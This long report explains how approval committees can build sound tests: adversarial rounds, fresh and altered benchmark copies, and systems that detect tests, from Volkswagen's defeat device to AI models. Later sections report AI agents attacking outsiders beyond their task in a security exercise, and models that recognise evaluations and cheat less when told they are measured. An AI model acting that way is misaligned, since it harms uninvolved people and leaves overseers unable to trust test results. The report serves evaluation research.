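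The hate-speech project had a useful defence against narrow patches. For about half the entries in its last three rounds, annotators also wrote a version with a small change that reversed the correct answer. A model that had only learned to flag a particular word would get one of the two wrong. A committee could test a braking system the same way by pairing a pedestrian who steps into the road with one who stops at the kerb.

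### Why more rounds may stop helping

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out how far repeated rounds can take a system. In their model, each round has three steps:

1. Developers build a system that fails on at most a share ε of the current data.
2. Annotators find all the cases in the domain on which it fails.
3. The organisers mix these failures with the original data and all earlier failures, in equal parts, to make the data for the next round.

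The final answer to any case is the majority vote of the systems from all the rounds. Suppose ε is 1 per cent and the original data match the domain. The first system fails on 1 per cent of the domain. Those failures make up half of the second round's data, so the second system, which fails on 1 per cent of the whole mix, can fail on at most 2 per cent of them. Both systems are therefore wrong on at most 2 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.02 per cent, of the domain. The same reasoning gives at most 0.03 per cent for the first and third systems and 0.06 per cent for the second and third. A majority vote of three is wrong only where at least two systems fail, so its error is at most the sum of these figures, 0.11 per cent.

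Three rounds thus make the error proportional to ε² instead of ε. Further rounds can't guarantee a higher power of ε, because each set of failures makes up a shrinking share of the mix. Once the mix has 20 equal parts, a system can fail on a fifth of any one part and still meet its 1 per cent target. It can therefore fail on cases that earlier systems handled correctly.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the error stays at or above ε²/8 however many rounds follow. In this example that is about 0.001 per cent, far below 0.11, so the theorem allows some improvement after the third round but rules out a guarantee of steady progress towards zero. They also simulated the process 100 times on a set of images and 50 times on a set of sentence pairs. The error stayed above zero even though a perfect solution existed, and runs that began badly tended to stay bad.

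Suppose a committee's suite contains 20 past failures, each widened into five test cases, and the pass mark is 95 out of 100. A system that has forgotten how to handle one of those failures could fail all five related cases and still pass. The committee could prevent this by setting a separate pass mark for each failure.

Wrong answers in the test's answer key do even more damage. Suppose 200 of 10,000 yes-or-no cases have answers that are no better than a coin toss. A system that fails on 1 per cent of the sound cases will produce 98 real failures, plus about 100 apparent ones among the 200. More than half of the "failures" then come from bad cases, and a committee that adds them all to its test will increase the share of bad cases in it. Shirali and colleagues prove that this happens generally when the share of randomly labelled cases is larger than ε. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified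 fits this pattern, since well over half of the tasks that a strong model kept failing were faulty.

The researchers also studied a layered design that reduces the error below the ε² limit. It runs the three-round process three times and combines the three results in a final vote. Each new run starts from data that include the failures of the previous runs' majority votes. The error then becomes proportional to ε³, though one might have hoped for ε⁴. This takes nine sequential rounds of collecting failures instead of three, and a third layer would take 27. The result is a vote among nine systems, which an approval authority could hardly ask manufacturers to build, and the gain still assumes that annotators find every failure.

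### Twenty rounds in practice

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran many more rounds than earlier studies. To keep this affordable, they used only ten passages and asked whether a sentence followed from the passage. Three separate groups of workers each wrote 550 sentences a round for 20 rounds. One group wrote without seeing any model's answers, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. At least three other workers checked each sentence.

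The researchers then trained the same starting model on each group's sentences and compared the resulting models on 979 test sentences, which experts had written without trying to fool a model. People got 93.2 per cent of these right. Ordinary sentences gave the best model after the first four rounds, but by round 20 the order had reversed. The model trained on sentences aimed at a changing target got 84.4 per cent right and made 26 per cent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences, which implies that the latter got roughly 79 per cent right.

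This is consistent with the theorem, which describes a worst case and a vote among systems, whereas Wallace and colleagues trained a single model on all the data. But it shows that three rounds is a poor stopping rule, because here the benefit of collecting failures appeared only later. The researchers stopped at 20 rounds because progress was levelling off.

The gain was also largely confined to the ten passages. On two outside tests of the same skill, which used other passages, all three models did about as well as the model they had started from. If the declared domain is inference in general, a committee that tested only on the ten passages would have mistaken the gain for general progress. The sentences aimed at failures also cost about twice as much each, though the researchers consider them better value in the long run.

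### Replaying an incident with an AI agent

The same process works for AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a computer-security exercise with internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and found that some agents had acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to tamper with a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with this model.

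To learn why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the case without an internet connection (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, 2026). An agent on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers edited the summary from just before the harmful step and let the model carry on for up to 50 turns, while another program invented realistic responses from the model's tools. This let them change what the model knew and leave the rest of the situation as it was.

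The researchers made up to 16 edits, each adding evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider or that the internet connection was real. With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet when it resumed the task, it went ahead in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it went ahead in only three of 25 runs. Missing information about the target therefore can't fully explain the behaviour, and a developer who only labelled outsiders more clearly would probably not have fixed it.

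Of the seven models in this part of the study, all except Claude Opus 5.5 often went ahead in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

The researchers then generalised the incident into 100 simulated scenarios. In each, a model had a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it, and could try to reach the target by attacking an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it attempted the final harmful step | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
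|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | harmful or not allowed |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might well do worse if the attack were easier. A committee that recorded only passes and failures would miss this. The stated reasons are uncertain evidence because they come from the models themselves, but they suggest running the scenarios again with the obstacles removed.

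Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but the rate rose with each newer OpenAI model. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of Anthropic's improvement is real, because its newer models also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct. All 100 scenarios are security exercises, so they don't show how the models would treat outsiders during other work.

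### Failures are a biased sample

A test built from failures contains only those that people noticed and reported. Reversing cars account for 7 per cent of pedestrian crashes in the raw German crash data, but 17 per cent after the data are weighted to match police records. A committee that drew cases in proportion to the raw data would include less than half as many reversing cases as it should. Even police records leave out most near misses, and a company with many cars on the road or an honest reporting system will supply more failures than its rivals.

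Such a test also depends on which systems were in use when people collected the failures. Suppose systems A and B each fail in 5 per cent of the domain, in unrelated places, and the committee builds its test entirely from A's failures. A will score zero and B about 95 per cent, though they are equally good. If the committee had used B's failures instead, the scores would be reversed.

A committee therefore needs a separate random sample from the whole declared domain. On that sample, A and B would both score about 95 per cent. Unlike passing 300 random cases, passing 300 cases derived from old failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate. It shows only that the system can handle problems somebody has already found, which is still worth knowing before approval.

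The committee should publish separate scores for the failure-based test and the random sample, because an average would depend on how many old failures it included. It can also add a newly discovered scenario to the declared domain, so that the random draw includes it as often as it occurs in real use. If the scenario is rare but dangerous, the committee should put extra cases in the failure-based test, or add them to the random sample and correct the score for their frequency.

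## Measuring generalisation with fresh and altered copies of old tests

Once a committee has fresh cases, it can test a system on both the old and new ones and compare the scores. A system that does much better on the old cases may do so partly because it has seen them before. Researchers have made this comparison for image recognition, school mathematics and more than a hundred machine-learning competitions. The differences they found range from zero to 15 percentage points.

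### The gap and its margin of error

A system's scores on known and fresh cases both depend partly on which cases happened to end up in each set, so the generalisation gap between them has a standard error. If the system passes a share p₁ of n₁ known cases and a share p₂ of n₂ fresh ones, the standard error is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

Suppose a system passes 90 per cent of 400 known cases and 82 per cent of 400 fresh ones. The gap is 8 points, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/400 + 0.82 × 0.18/400) = 0.024, or 2.4 points. The true gap probably lies within two standard errors of that, between about 3 and 13 points. With only 100 cases in each set, two standard errors would be about 10 points, and an 8-point gap could be due to chance. Detecting a gap as small as 2 points takes roughly 2,000 cases in each set.

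Altered copies need fewer cases because each copy can be compared with its original. Suppose the second set consists of altered versions of the same 400 cases, and the system passes 40 originals whose copies it fails and fails 8 originals whose copies it passes. The gap is again (40 − 8)/400, or 8 points, but the margin shrinks to about 3.4 points because the system did equally well on both versions of the other 352 cases.

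### When the fresh cases are harder

The formula accounts only for chance. If the fresh cases are 8 points harder than the old ones, the results in the example are no evidence of tuning. Adding more cases would reduce the random error but would not correct for the difference in difficulty.

To check this, the committee can give both sets to people who have seen neither. It can also run control systems that could not have been influenced by the old cases, because their developers either finished them before the test came out or can show that they never had access to it. Suppose one control system scores 74 per cent on the known cases and 69 on the fresh ones. Difficulty then probably accounts for about 5 of the 8 points, leaving 3 to be explained. This calculation applies the earlier formula for over-design, using another developer's system in place of the uninformed design, which nobody built.

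The correction adds uncertainty. With a single control system and 400 cases in each set, the remaining 3 points have a margin of error of up to 8, so the committee needs several controls or far more cases. The controls also have to be reasonably good at the task, because a system that fails nearly everything can't do much worse on harder cases and would make any two sets look equally difficult.

### Two image tests rebuilt from the original instructions

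CIFAR-10 is a collection of very small labelled images of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet has larger labelled images of a thousand kinds. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. The new CIFAR-10 test set had 2,000 images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from. The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 images from the photo site Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and the researchers paid online workers to check the labels.

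| System | Original test | New test | Rank on original | Rank on new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Random features (older method), CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| Best on ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every system scored lower on the new tests, by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet, but their ranking barely changed. Recht and colleagues doubt that adaptive overfitting caused the drops. If it had, the newest systems should have lost the most points, because they came after the most rounds of tuning, but they tended to lose the fewest. The researchers concede that tuning which inflated every score by the same amount would not show up in this comparison.

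Measuring the drop in percentage points makes the newer systems look sturdier than they were, because a system near 100 per cent accuracy has few points to lose. The best CIFAR-10 system's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 per cent, while that of the older method in the table less than doubled. This doesn't prove tuning, because a test that was harder for every system could produce the same pattern. But an approval authority cares about failures, and the best system's error rate had the largest proportional increase.

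The new ImageNet pictures seem to have been harder. For each picture, the researchers recorded what share of the workers agreed that it showed the named object. They then built three versions of the test from the same pool, all with correct labels. On the version with average agreement of 73 per cent, systems scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test. At 85 per cent agreement they scored 3.2 points lower, and at 93 per cent they scored 2.1 points higher, so choosing clearer pictures moved the result by about 14 points.

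The first version was meant to match the original, whose pictures had 71 per cent agreement. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that it didn't, and used coins to explain why. Suppose one pile holds trick coins that always land heads, another holds fair coins, and each coin is flipped ten times. About one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. Those fair coins have the same record as the trick ones, but in the next ten flips they will land tails about half the time. Similarly, only about ten workers had judged each picture, and the Flickr pool probably contained more unclear pictures than the original test, so some unclear pictures scored well by chance and went into the new test as clear.

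When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture again, agreement was 85.2 per cent for the originals and 80.7 per cent for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they could not explain 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop. More than two-thirds of the drop therefore came from a mismatch in difficulty that careful researchers had tried to prevent. A committee that matches cases by difficulty should measure the difficulty again afterwards, with different solvers.

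Testers should not rely on people alone to judge whether a new test is as hard as the old one. In a small check on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people did about equally well on the original pictures and on the new ones that models most often got wrong.

### Kaggle's random halves

Kaggle avoids the matching problem by splitting each test set at random into a public part and a private part that decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares scores on the two parts in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 entries.

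In most of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was under 2 points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. Five had larger differences. One of these had a split that wasn't really random, and the others had very small test sets, such as a public part with 90 cases or brain recordings from only seven people. The researchers suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum.

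They also looked separately at the top tenth of entries, where tuning should matter most. In the four largest accuracy competitions, one of which drew more than 35,000 entries, the public score was about a point too high in one and about a point too low in another. Chance explained the gaps between public and private scores less well for the top entries than for each team's first entry, so there may have been some overfitting, but it was small. A later review, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), also finds that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variation.

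The study does not measure changes in rank. When hundreds of teams have almost the same score, a tiny random difference can move a team many places, so a reshuffled ranking is poor evidence of overfitting. The researchers still judged the public scores a sound guide to which entries were among the best.

These results apply to adaptive overfitting when the answers are secret. Kaggle's contestants could see the test cases but not the answers, and they learned only their scores on the public part of the test.

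### New problems in school mathematics

GSM8k is a collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published with answers in 2021. To test whether language models had come to depend on it, the data company Scale AI commissioned a set of new problems in the same style, called GSM1k. Annotators wrote 2,108 problems. The company dropped those on which a second solver got a different answer, then discarded others until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8k's, which left 1,205. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports that the annotators earned about $180,000, or roughly $150 for each problem kept.

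Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways whether the new problems were as hard as the old ones. People trying to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 22 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. With only 14 solvers, that difference could easily be luck, but it gives no sign that the new set was harder. A check with two older models is weaker evidence, because one of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1 per cent of the problems in either set.

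| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Gap (points) | Gap with another prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |

With sets of this size, chance alone can produce a gap of 2 to 4 points. The strongest models had no clear gap, but several smaller ones had gaps too large to be due to chance. The same three models led on both sets, but the order below them changed. Math-Shepherd scored 2 points higher than Claude 3 Opus on the old problems and 7 points lower on the new ones, so a buyer who relied on GSM8k would have picked the wrong model.

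The last column of the table shows how much the choice of prompt can affect the result. DeepSeek-Math's score on GSM8k rose from 18.7 to 76.0 per cent with the second prompt, which used different worked examples and a different answer format. This was probably because the automatic marker had been rejecting correct answers in the wrong format. The model's gap went from slightly negative to one of the largest in the study, so a committee that had tried only the first prompt would have cleared it.

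Contamination explains part of the gaps. Models that gave a higher probability to GSM8k's exact text tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had a large gap even though it did not give the text an especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about the solutions reached it indirectly, through the data its developers used to reward good reasoning. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their training data included a few GSM8k problems.

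### What happens when the numbers change

Writing new problems at $150 each is expensive, so other researchers have altered existing ones. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8k questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models. In another set, they added remarks that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. One question about picking kiwis mentions that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five.

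| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names made little difference on average, while changing the numbers had a larger effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, and also hypothesised that current language models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

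The second column of figures doesn't support such a broad conclusion. GPT-4o's score barely changed and o1-mini's rose. The drops in other models are also less certain than they look, because the researchers' main test treated the original score as exact, although it came from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini's 88 per cent has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, more than the 5.9 points the model lost. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) argued for a test that allows for chance in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under that test's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. Neither test uses the pairing between each original question and its altered versions. The natural analysis compares each question with its own versions, because fifty versions of the same 100 questions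 don't add to the number of independent questions.

The published results also appear to contain copying errors. Llama 3 8B and its instruction-trained version scored 61 and 74 per cent on the original questions, yet are listed with identical scores and spreads on the altered ones.

The new numbers were also somewhat larger, with more three-digit answers. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed that two of the models add numbers of this size almost perfectly, so harder arithmetic is probably not the main cause, but it could account for a point or two.

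The irrelevant remarks had a far bigger effect, which no plausible statistical correction would remove. GPT-4o coped with new numbers but lost more than 30 points when the remark was added, which is evidence of sensitivity to distraction rather than of memorised answers. Pupils also learn that every figure in an exam question is there for a reason. A buyer whose customers write rambling questions would want to know about this weakness.

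### Small changes that call for a different method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is based on 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection taken from American school competitions. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard variant of each problem, both close to the original wording. The method that solves the original problem also solves the simple variant, but not the hard one.

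| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the hard variants are harder than the originals, so the drops in the last column can't be taken as evidence of memorisation. They read the models' answers to find out what went wrong. One original problem asks for the chance that three people picked at random from a round table of ten sit next to each other, which is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three are picked in order and the second must sit beside both the first and the third, which lowers the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the new problem to the old one and answered 1/12. The researchers estimate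 that mistakes of this kind made up about 40 per cent of o1-mini's errors and 25 per cent of Claude's, but they read only 20 errors for each model.

The study also offers a cleaner measure of memorisation, because 164 of the 279 problems came from the part of MATH published for training and 115 from the part reserved for testing. After a simple change to the problems, MetaMath-13B's score fell from 32.3 to 7.3 per cent on the training problems but rose from 5.2 to 7.8 per cent on the test problems. If the simple changes had made problems harder in general, the test score should have fallen too. The difference between the two shifts in score, about 28 points, is attributable to the model's earlier exposure to the originals or very similar problems. Neither of o1-mini's scores moved by more than 3 points.

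### Whether the gaps have closed

By early 2025, the strongest models showed only small gaps on tests of this kind. In 2024, Saurabh Srivastava and colleagues had rewritten MATH problems with new numbers and reported drops of 58 to 80 per cent. The best model they tested was GPT-4. Huang and colleagues found no drops nearly that large with their simple variants, which they took as a sign of progress. Researchers have continued to build altered tests, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes several, including one that changes the numbers at six scales.

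A model can score as well on new problems as on old ones and still have memorised the old ones. If it can solve almost any school problem, having seen the old ones does not raise its score. Zhang and colleagues made this point about Mistral Large, the only model in its family without a gap between the two scores. They thought it unlikely that the company had removed GSM8k from that one model's training data, and more likely that the model had become good enough for the leak not to matter.

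More recent evidence suggests that leading models still memorise tests. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, hid one wrong option in each multiple-choice question and asked the model to guess it. A wrong option usually can't be worked out from the question, so a model that reproduces it exactly has probably seen it before. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all succeeded far more often on older public tests of machine learning and finance than on questions the researchers had just generated. This is strong but imperfect evidence of memorisation, because some options follow a pattern that a model can continue, and the older tests may have more of them.

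The method doesn't show how much memorisation raised a model's score. That probably depends on how hard the test is for the model. Memorisation adds little on school arithmetic, but it probably still helps a great deal on SWE-bench Verified, which has faulty tasks.

Islam and colleagues also show how cheap fresh test cases have become. Their program wrote 1,854 questions from five textbooks for $515, or 28 cents each, and experts found 3 wrong answers in a random sample of 202. Checking also took the experts 118 hours. The program used Gemini to write the questions and Claude to check them, and the researchers then tested both models, so a committee that copies the method should use models from companies it isn't assessing. The committee would also need matched old questions to measure the gap between a model's scores on old and fresh questions.

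### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what developers could see. Kaggle contestants never saw the answers. Researchers using ImageNet could see them, but by custom trained only on a separate training set. GSM8k's problems and answers were online, and language-model developers train on text from across the internet. The clear gaps appear where the answers could most easily reach the training data, and mainly in models too weak to solve the problems without having seen the answers.

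Incentives differ too, and none of these studies covers a product whose approval depended on the test. The closest comparison in this field is probably the IIHS crash test on the untested side, where three of seven SUVs fell from good to marginal or poor. A committee should therefore not take Kaggle's small differences as reassurance about its own test.

People also draw different conclusions from the same numbers. A researcher can reasonably say that the original ImageNet benchmark worked, because it ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the rebuilt test. But an authority that required 80 per cent accuracy would have approved the best systems on the original test and none on the rebuilt one. Neither score is a product's accuracy in use, which depends on how clear its input pictures are. The authority has to specify that clarity when it declares the domain.

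### Which measures to publish

The headline figure should be the score on fresh cases, with its margin of error. This score is the best estimate of how the system will do on other cases from the domain, and it stays valid even if people disagree about how hard the old test was.

The committee should publish the gap as a second figure, next to the control systems' gaps on the same two sets. If the product's gap is 8 points and that of a system never exposed to the old cases is 5, readers can see that 3 points remain to be explained. The committee should use identical settings for both sets. Where answer format can affect the marking, it should repeat the comparison with a second prompt, as Zhang and colleagues did.

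Results on altered cases belong in a separate table with one row for each kind of change. A drop in score after a change that leaves the task equally hard suggests that the system depends on the known case. A drop after an added distraction, or after a change that calls for a new method, is evidence about robustness or ability instead. Averaging these drops together would hide which problem the developer has to fix. Changes in rank are too sensitive to small score differences between nearly tied systems to measure over-design.

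For new tests, the committee can avoid most of the problem of unequal difficulty by writing all the cases at once and splitting them in half at random before anyone sees them. It publishes one half and keeps the other secret. The halves differ in difficulty only by chance, which the formula already covers, so a few years later the committee can run systems on both and compare the scores without matching the cases for difficulty. Recht and colleagues would have preferred such a hidden half to rebuilding the tests, but knew of none for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Developers learn a little about the secret half each time the committee reports scores on it, so the committee should report them rarely.

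## Systems that can tell they are being tested

Even freshly drawn test cases give misleading results if a system behaves differently when it detects a test. It may recognise a test from the measuring equipment, an empty test track, or a task too tidy to have come from a customer.

The generalisation gap can't reveal this problem. Suppose a system fails in 1 per cent of cases when it detects a test and in 10 per cent otherwise. If it detects every test, it will score about 99 per cent on both old and fresh cases, so the gap is about zero. Drawing more cases only makes the examiner more certain of a failure rate that doesn't apply outside the test.

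### Volkswagen's two modes

In the clearest example, Volkswagen engineers deliberately built software that could detect an emissions test. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with engine software that had one mode for tests and another for the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency described the software in a notice of violation in September 2015. It used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running to work out whether the car was in an official test. In the laboratory a car stands on rollers, follows a published pattern of speeds and never turns a corner, so the test was easy to recognise.

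Software in some Volkswagen cars ran the emission controls fully during tests but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Researchers at West Virginia University were not looking for fraud when they found the discrepancy. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had commissioned them to measure what diesel cars emit in normal driving. In 2013 they fitted portable measuring equipment to three cars and drove them on public roads.

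| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | at or below the limit on most routes |

Both Volkswagens had met the limit on laboratory rollers. Their higher emissions on the road did not alone prove that they recognised the test, because hills and traffic can make a road trip harder on the emission controls than a laboratory cycle. The BMW was a rough comparison, showing that a diesel car could stay near the limit on real roads.

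Finding the cause took more than a year. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars, but California's air regulator tested repaired ones and found that they still emitted too much on the road. The regulator then put a car back on the rollers and ran one part of the official cycle over and over, and emissions climbed there too. Volkswagen admitted what the software did in September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 models.

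An unusual driving pattern can therefore help against software that looks for the official one. But the steering wheel stays still in any roller test, even if the examiner picks the speeds at random, so a system that recognised tests by that clue alone would have passed them all.

### Europe takes the test onto the road

Other companies' cars also did worse outside the laboratory than in it. In 2014 the ICCT collected on-road measurements from 15 modern diesel cars and found that they emitted, on average, about seven times the European limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Over-design could explain most of that excess without any test recognition. A manufacturer could have designed the emission controls for the narrow range of temperatures and speeds in the laboratory test.

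The European Commission began work on a road test in 2011, and from September 2017 new car models had to pass it as well as the laboratory test. Portable equipment measures the car's emissions during 90 to 120 minutes of town, country and motorway driving in ordinary traffic. The driver follows no set pattern of speeds, so no two trips are the same. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometre. For new models from 2020, this fell to 1.43 times the limit, or 114 milligrams, with the remaining margin meant to cover the portable equipment's measurement error.

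The road test helps against both problems because it varies the driving and removes most of the laboratory's clues. But its rules still set limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, and a trip outside those limits doesn't count. Europe later added checks on cars already in use, which independent laboratories may also carry out. These checks matter because the examiner can get a car from its owner instead of one the manufacturer has prepared.

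### Noticing, saying and acting

A language model can recognise tests without being programmed to, because its training data include published tests and articles about them, and many test scenarios look artificial. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, warns that a model which can both deceive and recognise tests may appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently after release.

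A model can recognise a test without saying so, and even when it does say so, its behaviour may not change. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives figures from AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. An examiner who counted only the model's remarks would have concluded that test recognition was becoming rarer.

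A little algebra shows what the examiner needs to know. Let r be the share of tests in which a system believes it is being tested, and d the share of ordinary use in which it wrongly believes the same. Let f₁ be its failure rate when it believes it is being tested, and f₂ its failure rate when it doesn't. If the cases are otherwise alike, then

failure rate in use − failure rate in tests = (r − d) × (f₂ − f₁).

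With invented figures for three systems that all suspect a test in 96 per cent of tests, the results are very different:

| Suspects a test in ordinary use | Failure rate when it suspects a test | Failure rate when it doesn't | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 10% | 1.4% | 9.6% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A system is dangerous if it recognises tests and behaves differently in them, because its results don't show how it will behave in ordinary use. Volkswagen's cars were an extreme example. Test results are nearly right for a system that also treats most ordinary use as a test, since it behaves much the same in both. A system that recognises tests but doesn't change its behaviour can also be tested accurately.

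### What AI models did in 2026

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

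This is strong evidence that the model noticed it was being tested, or at least suspected it, since it may have considered the possibility without concluding that it was true. The result gives a value for r but not for the other three quantities in the formula. A model that wondered whether it was being tested just as often in ordinary use would get the same 96 per cent.

In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). That conclusion is reasonable, because good conduct in a test the model suspected might reflect how it always behaves or only how it behaves under suspicion, and the test can't show which.

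There is less evidence about d. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model released in June, says that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. If so, r is well above d for that model, and what matters then is whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic had so far seen "only modest behavioral effects". Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

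Anthropic has also tried to measure whether a model both notices a test and acts on that. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in a critical essay, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, since a model that double-checks its arithmetic because it suspects a test could score 6, and so could one that hides a bad habit for the same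 reason.

### Does behaviour change?

The most direct way to find out whether a system behaves differently when it knows it is being tested is to run the same task twice and mention the test only once. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that offered the model a tempting way to cheat. The added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards.

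| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2's behaviour clearly depended on what it had been told. The effect of suspicion could be larger than the 27-point drop, because the model may already have suspected a test in some runs without the line about measuring behaviour. It could also be smaller, because that line works partly as a hint to behave well. The author did the work in a couple of days, on one artificial task, and calls it very tentative.

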